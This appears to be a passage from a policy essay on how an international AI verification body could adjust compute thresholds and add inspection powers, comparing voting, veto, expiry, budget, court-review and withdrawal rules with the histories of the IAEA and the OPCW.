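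*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes another pressure to widen inspections. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a government could hide a large training run by splitting it among data centres with, for example, 5,000 chips each. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The body would then inspect many more buildings and people, even though its purpose was still the one its members first agreed.

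To keep compute thresholds up to date, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends a regular expert panel and regulators with the authority to act quickly. It cites the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its thresholds without the full approval of the European Parliament. The panel would lower the threshold when a new model matched an earlier one's test results with less computation, and would leave a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

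Under *CWC Treaty Article 15*, administrative or technical changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention's annexes can also skip the full amendment process, but even this faster procedure can be slow. McLeish recounts that in October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding the type of nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, to the Convention's list of chemicals. The Executive Council was not due to meet on the proposal until mid-January, and by then Russia had submitted five more proposals. In those three months, at the threefold rate, AI developers would have cut the computation they needed by about a quarter.

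A charter could allow quick changes within limits. Members would describe the capabilities that concern them, let technical staff adjust the threshold to match, and set a floor that the staff could not go below without a vote. The floor might be the point at which inspections would reach computers owned by individuals. No study cited here proposes such a floor. The idea comes from the dispute over the IAEA's state-level concept, which arose partly because nobody had settled in advance how much the staff could decide by their own judgement.

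### The choices and their warning signs

Rules other than the threshold may also need to change. The table lists the main choices about new powers and, for each, a sign that the members' rule is failing. These signs are inferred from the histories of two agencies, which can show that a rule has failed before but not how often it fails.

| Choice | Precedent | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Each state consents to a new power | Additional Protocol | The states that cause most concern stay out |
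| Members vote for a new power that applies to all | OPCW, 2018 | The same minority keeps losing and stops cooperating |
| A very large majority, or unanimity | Amendments to both founding treaties | Nobody tries to amend the charter, and staff reinterpret it instead |
| Special rights for leading states | Nuclear-weapon states; the Security Council | Inspectors find violations only in weaker countries |
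| Powers that expire | Joint Investigative Mechanism | Members trade renewal for favours, and skilled staff leave |
| A separate vote on money | OPCW budget for 2019 | A few donors pay for the most disputed work |
| Review by a court | The tribunal that ruled for Bustani | The same legal objection returns for years without a ruling |
| A right to leave | Chemical Weapons Convention | States prepare to leave when inspectors come close to finding something |

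### Individual consent or a vote

When each state decides for itself whether to accept a new power, as with the Additional Protocol, no government can complain that others imposed it. But a state with something to hide can refuse. Scher and colleagues would find that unacceptable, because they think anyone who built superintelligence would endanger everyone. If they are right, one capable developer's refusal may leave nobody protected, even when 140 states accept the agreement.

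A vote binds reluctant states too, but it may not change what they do. In June 2026 the IAEA's Board ordered Iran to account for its uranium. Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The OPCW's majority likewise could not get investigators into Assad's Syria, but the investigators succeeded because they could do most of their work from outside the country.

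This suggests dividing new powers by how much they depend on the inspected state's cooperation. Members could approve by vote the tasks that staff can carry out with their own resources, such as analysing satellite images or tracing who was responsible for an incident. A right to enter buildings or read training code would need each state's signature, since a state that had never agreed to it could refuse access. The division is an inference from the two agencies' experience, and some tasks would not fit it neatly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, even a task carried out from outside the inspected state extended every member's duty to cooperate.

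*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends that governments soon set up a limited system with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Baker reports that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The strongest systems have no known major failures, whereas the IAEA's older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared plants.

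This is good evidence for starting small, but weaker evidence for giving the first body flexible authority. Washington and Moscow signed a new treaty for the long-range missiles, and the Additional Protocol was also a new agreement, so in both cases governments had another chance to refuse. A founding charter that already contained the later powers would save time, but it would also confirm the suspicion that the modest inspectorate governments were asked to accept was a first step to something they would reject. If the founders expect to need stronger powers, they should list them openly and say who must agree before each one takes effect.

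### How large a majority

The OPCW's 2018 vote on attribution shows how much the outcome depends on the voting rule. Of the organization's 193 members, 82 voted in favour, 24 voted against and 26 abstained.

| Rule | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes cast (the actual rule) | 71 in favour | Passes with 77 per cent |
| Three-quarters of votes cast | 80 in favour | Passes |
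| Two-thirds, counting abstentions as votes | 88 in favour | Fails by 6 |
| Majority of all members | 97 in favour | Fails by 15 |
| Two-thirds of all members | 129 in favour | Fails by 47 |
| Consensus | No objection | Fails, with 24 objecting |
| The Convention's amendment rule | 97 in favour and none against | Fails on both counts |
| A veto for any state that voted no | That state's consent | Fails |
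| The draft AI treaty's rule | American and Chinese consent | Fails, as China voted against |

These results assume that every state would have voted the same way under any rule, which is unlikely. Britain and its partners knew they needed two-thirds of the votes cast and campaigned accordingly. Under a stricter rule, they would probably have spent longer persuading others and offered a weaker text. To reach two-thirds of all members, they would have needed all 26 abstainers and another 21 of the 61 states that neither voted nor abstained. A majority of all members would have required only 15 more votes, which seems achievable with more than two weeks of consultation.

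A sensible rule for new tasks might therefore require both two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of a majority of all members. The sponsors would have to win over some indifferent governments, but no single government could stop them. This too is an inference. The rule's drawback is that a government makes a proposal harder to pass by staying away, and many small countries may have little interest in AI inspections.

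That drawback could be serious when an agency has to respond to a violation. The IAEA's Board passed its June 2026 resolution on Iran by 21 votes to three. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026) names the three opponents as Russia, China and Niger. In September the Board voted by 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council. The OPCW's Executive Council requires the votes of two-thirds of all its members. Under that rule, each IAEA resolution would have needed 24 votes and both would have failed. Members may reasonably want to require a larger majority for creating a power than for using it.

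The IAEA's experience also shows the risk of setting the threshold for change too high. Under its Statute, two-thirds of all members must accept an amendment after the General Conference has approved it (the rule is quoted in PolicyRisk's *22 U.S.C. § 2026*). In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board. By June 2025, only 68 of the necessary 120 states had accepted it, just four of them in the two years since the previous report (IAEA, 2025). Niger and Senegal have since accepted it too, according to Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*. At two acceptances a year, the amendment would take effect around 2051.

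Although the Statute is difficult to amend, the agency's powers still grew through the Additional Protocol, which states could refuse, and through new readings of old agreements, which were much harder for a dissatisfied government to contest. Scher and colleagues observe that states have never amended the NPT or the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and have adapted to new problems through review conferences and separate treaties. If an AI body could hardly ever amend its charter, its powers would probably also grow by other routes. The drafters should make sure that at least one of those routes requires an open decision by the members.

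### Whether the leading AI states are bound

The nuclear rules can be lighter for the five states that already had the bomb because their weapons programmes are no secret. That reasoning does not apply to AI, because the most advanced and potentially most dangerous work takes place in the leading countries, and inspectors who could not examine it would miss the most likely sources of danger.

Scher and colleagues accept this, and their limits on training apply to the United States and China as well as to everyone else. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would still keep special rights, including a veto over inspections and over findings against themselves. They could invite selected countries to join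 a debate and see sensitive information, but not to vote.

The best argument for giving the United States and China vetoes is that neither is likely to join without them. Vetoes may be worth accepting when members are deciding whether to create a new power, because existing inspections can continue during a delay. A state's veto over inspections of its own data centres is much harder to defend, because it lets the state obey the treaty only when convenient. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the accusing nor the accused state takes part when the Executive Council votes on whether to stop a challenge inspection. An AI body could apply the same rule to decisions on inspections and findings, while letting the United States and China block changes to the charter.

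They might still refuse. A treaty that let inspectors into every member state except the two most important could be worse than no treaty if other governments believed that those two were covered. If such vetoes prove unavoidable, the body should at least publish each refusal, so that other governments know which data centres inspectors have not checked.

### Expiry and review

The Joint Investigative Mechanism ended more because Russia could veto its renewal than because it had an expiry date, but its end gave expiry dates a bad reputation. If the OPCW's 2018 decision had required renewal after a year by two-thirds of the votes cast, it might well have been renewed. The closest thing to such a vote was the one in November 2018 on the budget that funded the new work, which passed by 99 to 27, or 79 per cent.

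A power with no expiry date can outlast the majority that created it. Opponents of the OPCW's mandate in Syria need two-thirds of the votes cast to end it. In 2018, 82 of the 106 states voting supported the mandate. If 106 states voted again, 36 supporters would be enough to keep it. But if the mandate expired unless two-thirds voted to renew it, 36 opponents could end it even if the other 70 states wanted to keep it.

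Members could avoid both problems by requiring a two-thirds majority to create a power and a simple majority to renew it. In a vote of 106 states, the power would continue as long as 54 wanted it. Neither agency has used such a rule, so its effects here are inferred. Renewal votes also need to come early. In 2016, a late renewal interrupted the Joint Investigative Mechanism's work even though no state vetoed it. If members voted a year before a mandate ended, investigators could finish open cases and the organization could keep its experienced staff.

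The draft AI treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift its restrictions once researchers had shown over several years that they could make AI safe, and once strong controls on misuse were in place. But they leave the exact conditions open, and both founding members would have to agree. The lack of an end date is meant to protect the limits on training from short-term political pressure, which is reasonable if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe. The same argument is weaker for the inspectors' powers. A treaty could keep its ban indefinitely while requiring members to renew the most intrusive ways of enforcing it, such as monitoring where researchers work.

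The draft instead provides for a review conference every three years, to which the Executive Council invites all parties. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the interval may need to be shorter. Between conferences, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 27 at the threefold rate and 216 at the sixfold rate. More frequent reviews would help only if they led to decisions. In the draft, the other parties can discuss the treaty at a review conference, but the Council decides whether to change it.

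### Who pays

Under the draft treaty, only members of the Executive Council contribute to the regular budget, and the Council decides how much each pays. The United States and China would therefore fund the whole inspectorate at first. This spares poorer countries the expense and gives the two governments a clear reason to watch for waste. But either government could also weaken inspections without voting against them, by paying late or refusing to increase the budget.

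If all members had to pay, as at the OPCW, one government's refusal to pay would do less harm, but outvoted states would have to help fund work they opposed. Voluntary contributions from supporters would reduce that burden, but too many would make investigators dependent on the governments that most wanted a particular finding. A charter could require mandatory contributions to cover at least the salaries of anyone who decides whom to investigate.

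A separate budget line for each new power would let members see what the power costs and cut its funding without stopping routine inspections. But each extra vote gives opponents another chance to block a power they failed to stop earlier, as when abstentions in the Executive Council held up the OPCW's budget in October 2018. Members can prevent this by having the body that approved a power also approve its budget, under the same voting rule, and by continuing the previous year's funding until they agree on a new budget. The two agencies' histories suggest these safeguards, but the AI verification studies cited here do not discuss them.

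### Whether a court can review new powers

The legal dispute over the OPCW's 2018 decision has lasted more than eight years without a ruling, partly because an objecting state cannot by itself ask the International Court of Justice for one. A ruling might not have persuaded Russia, but it would have helped governments that were unsure whether they had a duty to cooperate.

Scher and colleagues would leave disputes to the Executive Council. An accused state would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for a reply. The short deadlines are meant to discourage governments from attacking a suspected site before they have heard the explanation. No court could work that fast, and judges might also need to see intelligence that governments would refuse to share.

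These are good reasons to keep courts out of urgent inspections, but they do not apply to a new permanent power. A charter could let a minority of members request an advisory opinion on whether the power is lawful, while inspectors go on using it in the meantime. With a threshold of a tenth of the OPCW's members, the 24 opponents could have made such a request in 2018, but they would have been too few to meet a threshold of a quarter. A deadline of a few months for requests would prevent a state from waiting until inspectors arrived to raise an old objection.

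Individuals may need protection even more than states do, since the draft treaty provides for interviewing researchers and tracking their employment. The treaty lets a researcher's home government oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, and it requires reports to the Executive Council to keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Governments must also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. But only a government can start the treaty's dispute procedure, so a researcher with a grievance would have to find one willing to complain. The IAEA and the OPCW mostly inspect governments and companies, so their histories offer little guidance on protecting individuals. The tribunal that ruled for José Bustani does show that an outside panel can hear one person's complaint against an organization, though it did not give him his job back.

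### How hard it should be to leave

A government that cannot accept a new power can, as a last resort, leave the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and a statement that "extraordinary events" have put the country's supreme interests in danger. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice. Unlike those two treaties, the IAEA's Statute specifically lets a member leave if it is unwilling to accept an amendment.

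Making it easy to leave restrains the majority, because a body that demands too much will lose members. But it also helps states that want to cheat. North Korea left the NPT and went on to test nuclear weapons, despite the sanctions that followed. In AI, a country might join to gain access to chips, build up its industry under the treaty's protection, and then leave.

The draft treaty guards against this with its year's notice and the surrender of large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger barriers that they chose not to include:

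- American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.
- Chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.
- Governments could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the treaty.

Each of these would make cheating harder by giving foreigners lasting control over a country's computers, which a later vote could not easily undo. If one government used its switch by mistake or during an unrelated dispute, the damage would also be permanent.

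Members have a stronger claim to a say over new powers when it is harder for them to leave. A government that can leave in 90 days has some protection even if others outvote it. The draft treaty gives most of its members neither an easy exit nor a vote on amendments. Its drafters could keep the strict exit rules for states that want to build forbidden systems, and let a state that objects to a new power stay under the old terms. The Additional Protocol works in much the same way. This option would leave gaps in the inspections, though, and if too many important states used it, the new power would have little practical effect.

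### Which mistake is easier to correct

People who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic will worry most about a body that acts too late. Others will worry more about foreign inspectors, restrictions on research and a permanent record of where scientists work. Scher and colleagues take these latter concerns seriously, but argue that racing to build superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the technology. The history of weapons inspectors provides no evidence for or against this forecast about AI.

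The history is more helpful on correcting mistakes, because it shows that restoring a lapsed power has been easier than taking one away. When the Joint Investigative Mechanism lapsed in November 2017, the OPCW's members replaced it within about seven months, although investigators lost time. Russia, by contrast, failed to end the OPCW's mandate in Syria. If AI risks resembled chemical attacks, which investigators can study afterwards, it would make sense to let doubtful powers expire and restore them when needed.

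A sufficiently dangerous training run would be different, because a missed warning could not be corrected seven months later. This supports the draft treaty's emergency clause, which lets an official tighten thresholds immediately for 30 days, but it does not support making such changes permanent without a vote. The draft does not expressly forbid the official from reissuing the same order when the 30 days run out. The body's charter should forbid this, so that members have to decide within a month whether to keep the change.
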